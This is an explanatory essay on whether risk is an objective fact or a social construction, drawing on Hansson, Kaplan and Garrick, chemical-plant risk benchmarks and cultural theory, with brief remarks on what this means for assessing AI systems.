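# Whether risk is an objective fact or a social construction, and what this means for assessing AI risk

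## What "risk", "objective" and "socially constructed" mean

In everyday speech, risk is the possibility that something unwelcome will happen. Researchers have disagreed for decades about what risk is. Objectivists hold that a risk's existence and size don't depend on what anyone believes or values. For example, a dam has some chance of failing next year, and an engineer's estimate of that chance can be right or wrong. Constructivists hold that risks are products of how societies select, describe and value possible harms, so there is no risk to measure until people have done this. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, called this perhaps the most fundamental divide in risk research. He judged both views untenable and argued that risk has both factual and value-laden components. The question matters for assessing AI systems because a developer who calls a model's risk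 "low" may be reporting a measurement, a judgement or a mixture of the two.

This disagreement split the committee that wrote a 1992 report on risk for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. The geographer John Adams (1997) recalled in *Hard facts and erratic people* that its members could not agree whether risk was actual and measurable or "culturally constructed". The report was meant to be a single agreed text. Instead, according to *Why talk of risk is full of hazards* (Hinde, 1997), engineers, statisticians and natural scientists wrote the first four chapters, which separated objective risk from the public's perception of it and treated the perception as flawed. Social scientists wrote the fifth chapter and opened it by declaring that this separation was "no longer a mainstream position". The launch meeting ended in shouting and hissing after a psychologist asked everyone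 to drop the phrase "social construction of risk".

Some of this trouble is about the meaning of words. One of the Society for Risk Analysis's first acts was to appoint a committee to define "risk". Kaplan (1997) recounts in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the committee gave up after four years and suggested that each author define the word in their own way, provided they explained it.

### Five meanings of "risk"

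Hansson sets out five technical meanings in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), and smoking can illustrate them all.

1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is one of the major risks that smokers face.
2. The cause of such an event. Smoking is the most important health risk in industrialised countries.
3. The probability of such an event. The risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%.
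4. The statistical expectation value of such an event, which is its probability multiplied by some measure of its severity. On the 50% figure, the risk to a group of 1,000 smokers is about 500 shortened lives.
5. The fact that someone decides with known probabilities. Doctors know the odds of the various diseases so well that the choice to smoke is a "decision under risk", an example from Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*.

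Two people can therefore argue about "the risk of smoking" while one means a disease and the other a percentage. Mathematicians have calculated expectation values since the 17th century, but analysts began calling them "risk" only with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents. The expectation value is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, and a plainer name for it is expected harm.

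Because these definitions include the word "unwanted", whether an event counts as a risk depends partly on what people want. Hansson (2005) points out in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that a tourist who hopes for a sunny week talks about the "risk" of rain, while a farmer in a drought talks about the "chance" of it. Both may accept the same 30% forecast but disagree about whether rain would be a harm, which no meteorologist can settle for them.

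### From a hazard to a number

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a corroded pipe, an icy pavement or an AI agent with access to a network. Exposure means the people or things the hazard could reach, and vulnerability means how badly it would harm them if it did. For the same hazard, exposure and vulnerability can vary separately. Children who slide on an icy pavement for fun are more exposed than pensioners who stay indoors, but a fall that bruises a child can kill a pensioner.

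One way to combine the parts is to multiply them. *Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) multiplies the probability that the hazardous event occurs, the probability that the person or object is exposed when it does, and the damage expected if both happen. Suppose a pipe has a 1 in 100 chance of bursting this year, a worker is within reach of it a quarter of the time, and a burst kills half of the workers it reaches. The expected harm to that worker is 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.00125 deaths a year. A fence that halves the time the worker spends near the pipe halves the expected harm, even though the pipe is just as likely to burst.

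Most real systems can fail in more than one way. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, therefore reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would the consequences be? An answer to all three is a triplet of a scenario s, a probability p and a consequence x, and the risk R is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

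Kaplan later gave the example of a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01%, whose consequences include $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and a loss of reputation, so x need not be a single number. A scenario s can also cover many possible events. "Pipe break", for example, includes breaks of every size, so an analyst has to decide where one scenario ends and the next begins. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still cites this definition for the quantitative characterisation of risk, and the European Union's AI Act defines risk in similar terms, as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm.

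Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that no finite list of scenarios can cover the infinitely many ways of failing, and that the danger lies in those nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and added a category, "other", to which the analyst must also assign a probability. This makes the list logically complete, but the analyst does not know what the category contains and can only judge from general experience how often such lists have missed something.

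Expected harm compresses the set of triplets into one figure:

E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N

Expected harm is convenient because it can be added across accidents. If an operation carries a 1% probability of an accident that kills five people and a 2% probability of another that kills one, the total is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 expected deaths. But hazards with the same expected harm can have very different worst cases. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills 10. Each has an expected harm of one death, yet the worst case at the first plant is a hundred times as large. Hansson, who uses these figures, adds a case from the nuclear literature in which a catastrophe barely affects the average. A meltdown that kills 50,000 people, with a probability of one in a hundred million per reactor-year, makes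 up only about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents.

Kaplan and Garrick concluded that "probability times consequence" is misleading as a definition of risk, and preferred "probability and consequence". Hansson also objects on moral grounds. There are reasons to prioritize preventing rare disasters, and an analyst who ranks hazards by expected harm alone has already decided against those reasons. Aven and colleagues find expected values informative for large populations but often not otherwise, and warn that no metric on their list is the risk itself.

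That warning separates a risk from a risk description. An assessment produces the description, which consists of scenarios, likelihoods, severities and the knowledge behind them. Aven and colleagues want analysts to state that knowledge and judge its strength by asking how well the assumptions are justified, how much reliable data there is and whether experts agree. Otherwise, a probability of 0.1 looks the same whether it rests on thousands of recorded failures or on one engineer's hunch. Objectivists and constructivists can both accept that people produce these descriptions, but they disagree about whether there is a risk independent of the description for it to match.

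### What a probability measures

That depends heavily on what the p in the triplet stands for. On the frequency reading, a probability is the fraction of cases in which an event happens, or would happen if the situation repeated endlessly. Coin tosses and valve failures suit this reading. But the endless series is imaginary, so Aven and colleagues call a frequency probability a "mind-constructed quantity" that analysts have to justify by showing that the situation really can repeat.

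The propensity reading treats probability as a property of the physical set-up. A coin and the way someone tosses it have a tendency to produce tails, much as a glass has a tendency to break. *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability*, a set of teaching notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, separates two versions of this reading. In the first, a fair coin has a very strong tendency to land tails about half the time over many tosses. In the second, it has a tendency of strength one half to land tails on this toss. Only the second version gives a probability to an event that can happen just once.

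On the remaining reading, probability is a degree of belief. Under the betting analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, your degree of belief in an event is 0.3 if you would be willing either to buy or to sell, for 0.3 units, a ticket that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose you price a win by horse A at 0.3, a win by horse B at 0.3, and a win by either at 0.5. A bettor can sell you the two separate bets for 0.6, buy the combined bet from you for 0.5, and keep 0.1 whichever horse wins. To avoid guaranteed losses like this, your prices must obey the rules of probability. But two people can both obey those rules and still have very different degrees of belief in the same event.

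Kaplan and Garrick thought that frequentists and subjectivists were both right but were talking about different things. They used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge, and then combined the two. For example, an analyst who does not know how often a valve fails can assign probabilities to the possible failure rates.

Whether risk depends on the observer depends on what "risk" means. Kaplan and Garrick describe a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in was no risk, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that risk is relative to the observer, and that a supposed "absolute risk" is always somebody else's perceived risk. This conclusion follows readily if probability is a degree of belief. The Stanford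 Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that supports the opposite view. A person who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain, but she runs no risk of being poisoned by one, because the species has no poison. In this ordinary usage, risk is a fact about the snake, whatever she believes.

In the mailbox case, frequentists avoid making risk depend on the observer, but they have to choose a reference class, which is the group in which they count. People who reach into a mailbox almost never encounter a snake among all the mailboxes in Los Angeles, but very often do among those that contain rattlesnakes. The man's mailbox belongs to both groups, so the probability that he encounters a snake depends on which group is used.

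### Three senses of "objective"

In its strongest sense, "objective" means independent of minds. The mass of the Moon is objective in this sense, and objectivism about risk is the claim that risks are too. "Objective" can also describe a result that someone reached impartially, for example by counting every case under a fixed rule, and without treating hopes as evidence. People also call a result objective when competent observers agree on it.

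A result can easily be objective in one of these senses but not another. One careful observer can follow an impartial procedure with nobody there to agree, and a whole profession can agree on a figure that rests on a shared mistake. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2013) distinguishes eight senses of the term, grouped by whether one would examine people's interactions with the world, an individual's reasoning, or a group's procedures. She leaves out independence from all human thought because, she argues, nobody can check for it. Researchers can, however, check whether a result lets them intervene reliably in the world, or whether independent methods give the same answer, as when a birdwatcher identifies a species by its colouring and again by its song. She cautions that such methods may still share a hidden source of error.

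Her argument does not refute objectivism, since a thing may exist independently of us even if nobody can verify that it does. But it does mean that objectivists need more than careful statistics and agreement among experts. These are evidence of impartiality and consensus, and objectivists need a further argument to show that a risk is a fact that would hold whatever anyone thought.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Kaplan quotes with approval, calls probability "subjective" because it describes a state of knowledge rather than a property of the real world. He also calls it "objective" because two reasoners with the same total background knowledge must assign the same number. His probabilities are therefore objective in the sense that such reasoners must agree, but they are not mind-independent. Whether evidence fixes a single number is disputed. Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of the degree-of-belief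 view, said he could not discern the logical relations that were supposed to fix it, and noted that other people disagreed about them.

### Three senses of "socially constructed"

"Socially constructed" is at least as ambiguous. It can mean that society causes something, as when people's beliefs about a risk help to produce it. When anti-lock brakes appeared, some insurers offered discounts because they expected fewer accidents. Adams reports that they later withdrew the discounts because claims suggested that drivers felt safer and drove more recklessly.

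"Socially constructed" can also mean that people describe something through social processes. Adams's example is the Davy lamp, a celebrated safety device that let miners work in seams full of methane and, he writes, led to more explosions. If deaths per miner or per ton of coal fall while total deaths rise, whether mining has become safer depends on the measure. Each measure is accurate, so someone has to choose among them, and a mine owner and a miner's widow may choose differently.

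In the strongest sense, something is socially constructed if shared attitudes make it what it is. Money is the usual example, because a banknote has value only while people treat it as valuable. The loss of reputation in Kaplan's fire example is also constructed in this sense, because it consists of what the neighbours think. The two injuries in his list are not, since they would be injuries whatever the neighbours thought.

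We can tell causing from constituting by imagining that everyone's attitudes change while their behaviour stays the same. The rate of car crashes would not change, but the reputation would. The distinction matters because an objectivist can readily accept the first two kinds of construction. Societies build bridges and choose the units for measuring them, but whether a bridge stands does not depend on what people think. Only constitution by shared attitudes contradicts mind-independence. Constructivists can reply that attitudes partly constitute every risk, because nothing counts as a harm unless somebody values what is lost. The case of the farmer and the tourist gives this reply some support.

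The death rate on British roads, the example over which Hinde's engineers and social scientists disagreed, is both socially constructed and objective. When she wrote, in 1997, the road death rate for British children was less than half what it had been in the 1920s, although there were far more cars. This was partly because parents no longer let their children play in the street or walk to school alone. The low rate is socially constructed in the causal sense, because fear of traffic and the habits it produced helped to lower it. It is also objective in the procedural sense, because clerks will count the same number of deaths whether they think the roads are lethal or harmless.

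The engineer who calls the figure objective and the social scientist who calls it constructed can therefore both be right. They still disagree over whether the figure shows that the roads are safe. Britain's Department of Transport thought it did, and would pay to calm traffic only where casualties justified the expense. But deaths per child don't account for how much children are exposed to traffic. If a road is so dangerous that parents keep their children away from it, no child deaths will be recorded there.

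## The case that risk is an objective fact

A road can have no child deaths because parents keep children away from it. This is a problem for anyone who equates risk with a casualty count, but not for objectivism. People who called such a road dangerous complained that the official figures failed to reflect the danger, which makes sense only if the danger differs from the figures. Objectivists think that in most talk about risk, people are likewise estimating, disputing and sometimes badly misjudging something that existed before they began.

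### Four arguments

Hazards can injure people before anyone has identified them. When car makers introduced air bags on a large scale around 1990, engineers had already run crash tests with dummies representing people of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. The air bags still caused many injuries, most of them minor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. These injuries did not depend on anyone classifying them as a risk, and the sociologist Eugene Rosa based a realist view of risk on much the same idea.

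Some harms may even be impossible to detect. Hansson imagines 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. Five more of them fall ill, but the increase is too small to distinguish from random variation. As a rule of thumb, epidemiologists can reliably detect only relative increases of about 10% or more, and this one is 5%. The chemical caused these five cancers even though nobody will ever describe them as its effect.

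This argument shows that harms and their causes don't depend on how people describe them. But a risk is a possible harm with some likelihood. A constructivist can accept that the chemical caused five cancers while denying that there was already a correct figure for how likely each person was to get one.

Ordinary speech gives objectivists some support, since we say that a harmless grass snake poses no risk even to someone who fears it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that risk is related to uncertainty partly as truth is related to belief. "I thought it was safe, but it was very risky" is as natural as "I thought it was Tuesday, but it was Wednesday". Speakers don't seem to have picked up this habit from engineers, since linguists have found that the technical definitions of risk have had almost no effect on everyday usage. However, usage shows only what people mean, and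 people once spoke just as factually about witches. The snake is also an easy case, because it has no poison and the probability of poisoning is therefore zero. The example doesn't show what would make a probability of 1 in 50,000 correct.

Frequencies can answer that question in fields with good records, such as commercial aviation. In *Airline safety* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Investigators study crashes, engineers and regulators change aircraft and procedures in response, and the death rate falls. This would be hard to explain if the rates reflected only attitudes to flying. Engineers did something similar with air bags, using data from real accidents to make the injuries rarer and milder. This success supports a fact about millions of flights,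 but it doesn't settle whether tonight's flight has a probability of its own.

The last argument is that if there were no facts about risk, no judgement about it could be mistaken. Suppose every engineer in a country follows the profession's rules and judges a dam to be safe, but the dam has a deep crack that their instruments cannot find. A constructivist can call an engineer mistaken for breaking the rules, but these engineers broke none. An objectivist can say the engineers were wrong about the dam.

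A constructivist might answer that they were wrong about the crack, which is a physical fact but not a probability. Probabilities are much harder to refute than claims about cracks. If an engineer gives the dam a 10% chance of failing this year, neither a failure nor a year without one shows that 10% was wrong. That takes many such forecasts, so the argument from error, like the argument from success, is strongest in fields with good records.

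### The technical form

Hansson calls the formal model behind technological risk analysis "objectivist expected utility". The model multiplies the probability of an accident by its severity to get the expected harm. The probability has to be a frequency or a propensity, not merely a degree of belief. The severity has to be proportional to something countable, usually deaths, so that an accident with twice as many deaths is twice as bad. In studies of risk perception, psychologists have treated expected harm as the "objective risk" and compared it with people's own ratings, which they call "subjective risk".

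The model spread with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen directed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Severe reactor accidents were too rare to count, so Rasmussen's team calculated their probabilities from smaller failures. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree runs in the other direction, from the failure of a safety system back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Pumps and valves fail often enough that analysts can get their failure rates from records, then combine those rates in the trees to calculate a probability for an accident that has never happened.

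In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary a few months later, but engineers kept using the method.

The meltdown that barely affects the average, which Hansson quotes from the physicist Bernard Cohen (1985), shows what the method does to a catastrophe. With 50,000 deaths and a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, its expected harm is:

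50,000 × 0.00000001 = 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor-year

Larger reactor accidents would cause an average of one death for every 2,000 years that a reactor runs. Cohen put this at about 2% of the average health effects of all reactor accidents, which implies a total of about 0.025 deaths per reactor-year. On these figures, a regulator who wants to save lives should worry much more about the smaller accidents that cause the other 98%.

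Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a US Supreme Court justice, applied this view to policy in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He argued that public alarm, reactions in Congress and the uncertainties of technical regulation reinforce each other, so that the United States spends heavily on small risks and neglects larger ones. One of his examples was a toxic waste site in New Hampshire, a swamp where no children played. The parties to a lawsuit agreed that the site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. They were fighting over $9.3 million of further cleanup that would have raised this to 245 days.

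Breyer proposed a small, prestigious group of civil servants with experience in several health and environmental agencies. It would compare risks across the government, set priorities and move resources to where they would save more lives, with some insulation from political pressure. The proposal depends on experts being able to compare risks much more reliably than the public or Congress can, though it doesn't strictly require probabilities to be mind-independent.

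Even if experts can measure risk objectively, it does not follow that they should decide which risks are acceptable. Hansson points out that people reasonably care whether someone takes a risk for their own profit or imposes it on others, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. He adds that people outside a field have to allow for the possibility that its experts are wrong, which may be a dominant part of the risk for them.

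### Which cases to count

If a probability is a frequency, its value depends on the reference class. Suppose a registry covers 10 million flights, 10 of which ended in a fatal crash (the figures are invented). Tonight's flight is on a small propeller plane with a very experienced captain and lands at a mountain airport.

| Reference class | Flights | Fatal crashes | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flights | 10,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
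| Small propeller planes | 1,000,000 | 5 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Mountain airports | 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Very experienced captains | 4,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 4,000,000 |

Tonight's flight belongs to all four classes, and although every row is a correct count, the highest frequency is 80 times the lowest. Counting only flights with all three special features doesn't help much, because the registry may contain only 300 of them, with no crashes, and nobody would conclude that the risk is zero. Anyone who uses an AI model's failure rate in tests to forecast how it will behave in use faces the same difficulty.

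The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But "propeller planes at mountain airports" and "experienced captains at mountain airports" may both have enough data, and neither class contains the other. Someone also has to decide how much data counts as reliable.

An objectivist can instead define the right class as one that no further factor would split into groups with different crash rates. Whether a class meets this condition does not depend on what anyone knows or chooses. The flight could then have one true probability, and the registry's rows would be evidence about it.

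This answer fails if the world is deterministic. In that case, the complete physical state of the plane, the weather and the crew before take-off determines whether the plane will crash. Dividing flights by this further factor splits every class into groups in which either every flight crashes or every flight lands safely. The only true probabilities are then 0 and 1, and "1 in 200,000" measures our ignorance of the details. Physicists usually treat radioactive decay as truly random, but it is unclear how much this kind of randomness affects whether a corroded pipe holds.

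Some devices can have objective probabilities even in a deterministic world. A small change in how fast a coin spins can change whether it lands heads, so the speeds that produce heads and the speeds that produce tails alternate in narrow bands of nearly equal width. Almost any smooth spread of speeds covers both sets of bands about equally, so about half the tosses land heads even if physics fixes each one. The bands are a fact about coins, whatever anyone believes. But the probabilities belong to a type of toss with some spread of speeds, and somebody still has to say which type is relevant. Engineers have no comparable account of most of the ways a chemical plant can fail.

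Some philosophers define risk without probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the modal account, on which an event is risky if it happens in a "close" possible world, meaning that little about the actual situation would have to change for it to occur. On this account, a plane that cleared a mountain by a metre was at risk of crashing, however rarely planes fly that low. The account doesn't require choosing a reference class, but it is far from clear how to define or measure the distance between possible worlds.

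### Events without a record

One-off events are an even harder case for a frequency view. Hansson notes that we can learn from crash statistics how often the air bags in an existing car model fail to open, but not how often they will fail in a new model with significant changes. Most types of reactor in use have never had a serious accident, so we can't tell from their records how likely one is.

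The single-case version of the propensity reading lets an objectivist say that such an accident still has a probability, but it doesn't provide a way to find that probability. Fault trees are supposed to provide one, but their results depend heavily on assumptions about how failures are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 probability of failure. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 1 in a billion. But one fire could destroy all of them. If the probability of such a fire is 1 in 100,000, the three valves are about 10,000 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent.

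Hansson thinks it is impossible in practice to find every dependency of this kind, or every chain of events that could lead to a major accident. He still considers fault trees an efficient way to find weak points in a design, which does not require a correct total.

### Deaths as the unit

In the severity half of the model, the choice of unit can change which of two hazards is larger, even though a death is a fact that anyone can count. Suppose one accident would kill ten people with 8 years left to live each, and an equally likely accident would kill three children with 75 years left each. The first is more than three times as bad when measured in deaths, but the second is worse when measured in years of life lost, by 225 to 80. Neither unit includes injuries or poisoned rivers.

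Objectivists can reply that choosing between height and weight doesn't make either of them a social construction. On this view, a hazard has objective numbers of expected deaths, expected lost years, and so on for every unit. The reply is fair, but objectivists who make it give up the single scale of size that Cohen and Breyer relied on.

Regulators don't always want severity to rise in proportion to deaths either. Around 2000, the Dutch limit for new chemical plants was a frequency of 0.001/N² a year for accidents that kill N or more people. Accidents that killed ten or more people could have a frequency of at most 1 in 100,000 a year, and those that killed a hundred or more at most 1 in 10 million. The limit was a hundred times lower for ten times as many deaths because it was meant to reflect the public's aversion to large accidents, which expected deaths leave out.

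### One plant, seven assessments

If risk analysts are measuring something real, different teams should get similar answers for the same plant. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in 1988–1990 with 11 teams from several countries. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the results differed greatly and that the organisers could not trace the reasons for the differences in enough detail.

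From 1998 to 2001, the ASSURANCE project repeated the exercise, with the tracing included in its design. Seven experienced teams from six countries analysed a real ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser factory (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a station for trucks. The teams received the same documents, visited the site together and shared the answers to their questions. Each team then identified hazards and calculated risks with its own methods. All seven also analysed the same eleven accidents, so that the organisers could compare their results step by step.

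Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. In the first round, their figures for a single event differed by up to four orders of magnitude. The organisers found that the teams had made different assumptions about the plant, such as lengths from 10 to 900 metres for the same 10-inch pipe. In a second round, everyone used the same pipe lengths, hours of operation and numbers of deliveries.

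| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

The pipe estimates give objectivism some support. Much of the disagreement disappeared once the teams were describing the same pipe, as one would expect if they had earlier been estimating different things. But part of the agreement came from shared inputs. Three teams gave the same figure for the plant's main feed pipe, 9 in 10 million a year. This is roughly the result of multiplying a generic rate of 1 break per 10 million metre-years by 10 metres and by the fraction of the year in which the pipe is in use. The teams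 had agreed on a reference class, but they could all still be wrong about this pipe.

In other cases, the teams could not agree on a class. Some took different failure rates from the same data source because they disagreed about which one was relevant. For the truck's unloading arm, one team considered four causes, including the truck moving off by accident, and found failure data for only one. It had to guess the other three, and these guesses produced an estimate far above everyone else's. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread elsewhere as basically one or two orders of magnitude, but their table shows a larger spread for the ship's unloading arm and for the truck's tank, where the spread grew.

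The teams also disagreed about consequences, sometimes because they meant different things by the same words. Some teams took a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean the instant release of all its ammonia. Others took it to mean a leak that the surrounding concrete wall would contain, and one took it to mean that 40% of the roof would break. For a burst pressurised tank, one team estimated that the gas could kill 1% of people at a distance of 570 metres, while another estimated 3,800 metres.

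Lauridsen and colleagues found much better agreement on ranking. The six teams broadly agreed on which accidents were most and least likely, and all six put the bursting of a truck's tank at the bottom. The seventh team did not calculate frequencies. It counted how many independent things would have to go wrong, without estimating how likely each was, and put the same accident among the most likely. Its least likely accidents included the failure of the ship's unloading arm, which most of the other teams had placed at or near the top.

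Later exercises varied the design. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes one in which national teams reviewed an existing analysis of a Hungarian plant as its inspectors would. *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods* (Ham, Marangon and colleagues, 2009) compared nine organisations' assessments of an imaginary hydrogen filling station with homes and a school nearby. The University of Pisa placed more than 20 accident scenarios in the red zone of its risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. The Norwegian firm GexCon placed all of its scenarios in the green zone, which meant that the station needed no further safety measures. The two had divided the axes of their grids differently, so "red" and "green" did not mean the same thing. But the organisations also disagreed about physical quantities, such as the probability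 that leaking hydrogen would not ignite, for which their estimates ranged from 0 to 0.85.

An error smaller than several of the gaps at the ammonia store would reverse the regulator's priorities in Cohen's example. If the meltdown is a hundred times as likely as he supposed, it causes 0.05 expected deaths per reactor-year, and its share of the total rises from 2% to about two-thirds. Breyer's expert group would face the same problem whenever it compared rare accidents. An earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems suggests that the group might not notice, because each team's stated margin of error was significantly narrower than the spread between teams.

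### What objectivists can reply

An objectivist can argue that risk can be objective even though the seven teams disagreed about it, just as there is a temperature even when thermometers disagree. They can add that the organisers traced many of the differences to specific causes, such as a wrong length or an ambiguous word. Lauridsen and colleagues judged that scientific knowledge of the physical processes was mostly good, and that the analysts' judgement significantly affected the results.

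We can check a thermometer against boiling water, but we can't check the estimate for a very rare accident by waiting for it to happen. An accident with a frequency of 1 in a million a year would happen only about once in a thousand years, even at a thousand identical stores. The benchmarks therefore leave open the possibility that each store has a true risk, but they seriously weaken the stronger claim, common in technical risk analysis, that the figure an expert calculates is the objective risk.

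Helene Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, tries to defend objectivity without that stronger claim. She accepts that people can describe every risk in several ways, and that risks involve value judgements and emotions. Her opponents infer that there are no objective risks, only subjective descriptions. Hermansson replies that this debate often takes "objective" to mean value-free, dispassionate and impartial. She instead draws a more context-sensitive account of objectivity from feminist epistemology, and argues that analysts should keep objectivity as an ideal.

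This is a defence of objective inquiry, and it doesn't by itself show that risks exist independently of minds. It does block the quick argument against objectivism that, because values influence a description, no facts can make the description right or wrong. The seven teams studied ammonia leaks because people value lives, but valuing lives doesn't make a 10-metre pipe 900 metres long. Lauridsen and colleagues also ask analysts to report their assumptions clearly enough for the authorities to trace and evaluate them, which analysts can do even if values influence their work.

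MacGillivray (2019) defends a stricter ideal, in which analysts weigh evidence, estimate quantities and choose models solely to match reality. Values still matter, but they belong in an explicit analysis of the decision. On this view, the team that had to guess how often a truck would drive off with the arm attached should have given its best estimate, even if a higher one felt safer. The planners could then have decided how much extra distance to put between the store and the nearest homes.

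## The case that risk is a social construction

In MacGillivray's account, analysts would estimate quantities first and leave values to the planners. Constructivists doubt that anyone can work in this order, because somebody has to decide which harms to look for, whose harms to count and how to model their causes before analysts can estimate anything. Some constructivists conclude only that societies shape the risks people see and describe, while others conclude that there is no risk until somebody describes one.

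In *The Songlines of Risk* (1999), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and policy at Harvard, drew on the travel writer Bruce Chatwin, who reported that Aboriginal Australians could not believe the land existed until they had seen it and sung it. Jasanoff proposed that industrial societies sing their fears about technology through formal risk assessment, because officials have to put a vaguely felt threat into the terms of risk assessment before they can perceive, predict or control it.

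### Different risks from the same evidence

Countries with the same evidence often respond to a hazard differently. In Jasanoff's examples, Americans fear cancer more than the British do, the French tolerate nuclear power better than the Germans, and Americans accept biotechnology more readily than Danes, Norwegians or Germans. If the evidence alone fixed how large a risk is, well-informed societies that shared it would agree, so something else must contribute. Jasanoff attributes the differences to each country's history, politics and culture.

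Jasanoff's comparison of Britain and the United States also covers what people admit they don't know. In 1993, the British analysts Brian Wynne and Sue Mayer urged scientists to admit that science cannot know some things. A year earlier, Simon Levin, then president of the Ecological Society of America, had urged ecologists to characterise uncertainty more boldly so that science would still inform decisions. Jasanoff attributes the contrast to differences in how the two countries make political decisions legitimate. Two papers are weak evidence for two national traditions, although she also draws on longer comparisons of regulation.

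A country's view of a risk can also change quickly. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck writes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made Americans far more alarmed about terrorism than Europeans, while Europeans remained more alarmed about the climate. He concludes that Americans and Europeans are "effectively living in different worlds". But the attacks were also new evidence, and they struck the United States, so Americans may have had good reason to think they were more exposed.

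Different reactions don't always mean that people disagree about the risk. A French voter and a German voter could agree on the chance of a reactor accident and disagree about whether the electricity is worth it. If they do disagree about the chance, one of them may have assessed it badly. *Beyond skeptical relativism* compares British and American evaluations in a case study of pesticide regulation. It finds a lot of room for interpretation, but it also finds that the British evaluation was less well constructed and less reliable, as well as less cautious, judged by the evidence and by widely shared standards of interpretation.

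National variation therefore shows that evidence alone doesn't determine how a risk is described, but it doesn't show that hazards or harms vary in the same way. For example, French tolerance of nuclear power doesn't affect whether the fuel melts when a reactor loses its coolant.

### How a way of life selects its dangers

*Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, starts from the large number of dangers people face. The Lele of Zaire, among whom Douglas had worked, suffered from fevers, gastroenteritis, tuberculosis, leprosy and pneumonia. Yet they worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis, which they generally blamed on the wrongdoing of a powerful person, such as a village elder.

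Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky thought that every society, including modern ones, has to select which dangers to attend to, because nobody can attend to them all. A society can't simply select the largest, because people learn how large a danger is only by attending to it. Douglas and Wildavsky proposed that people instead select dangers that help to defend their way of life, often because those dangers give them someone to blame for threatening it. On this account, American environmental groups stressed industrial pollution partly because distrust of large institutions held the groups together.

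Later versions of this "cultural theory" classify ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" is how strongly people belong to a bounded community, and "grid" is how much ranks and rules restrict what they may do.

| Way of life | Group | Grid | Dangers its members tend to stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Strong | Strong | Crime, disorder and other challenges to authority |
| Egalitarianism | Strong | Weak | Pollution and technologies run by large institutions |
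| Individualism | Weak | Weak | Threats to markets and personal freedom |
| Fatalism | Weak | Strong | None in particular, because they feel unable to control any |

The claim that people can't select dangers by size is too strong. A crude estimate can show which dangers deserve a closer look, just as a nurse in an emergency department sorts patients before anyone has diagnosed them. The biochemist Bruce Ames compared cancer risks in this way. As Jasanoff recounts, American regulators had concentrated on industrial chemicals, and Ames argued that most of these matter far less than identical or similar substances that occur naturally in food. Environmental groups replied that natural carcinogens were no reason to worry less about pollution. If Ames was right, regulators had selected dangers by something other than size, but he had to compare the sizes of those dangers to show this.

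A society selects which hazards it describes, but this selection doesn't create the hazards. The Lele caught tuberculosis whether or not they talked about it, and Mary Douglas later insisted that the dangers in her examples were real. The selection can still affect how much harm occurs, because people take fewer precautions against dangers they ignore.

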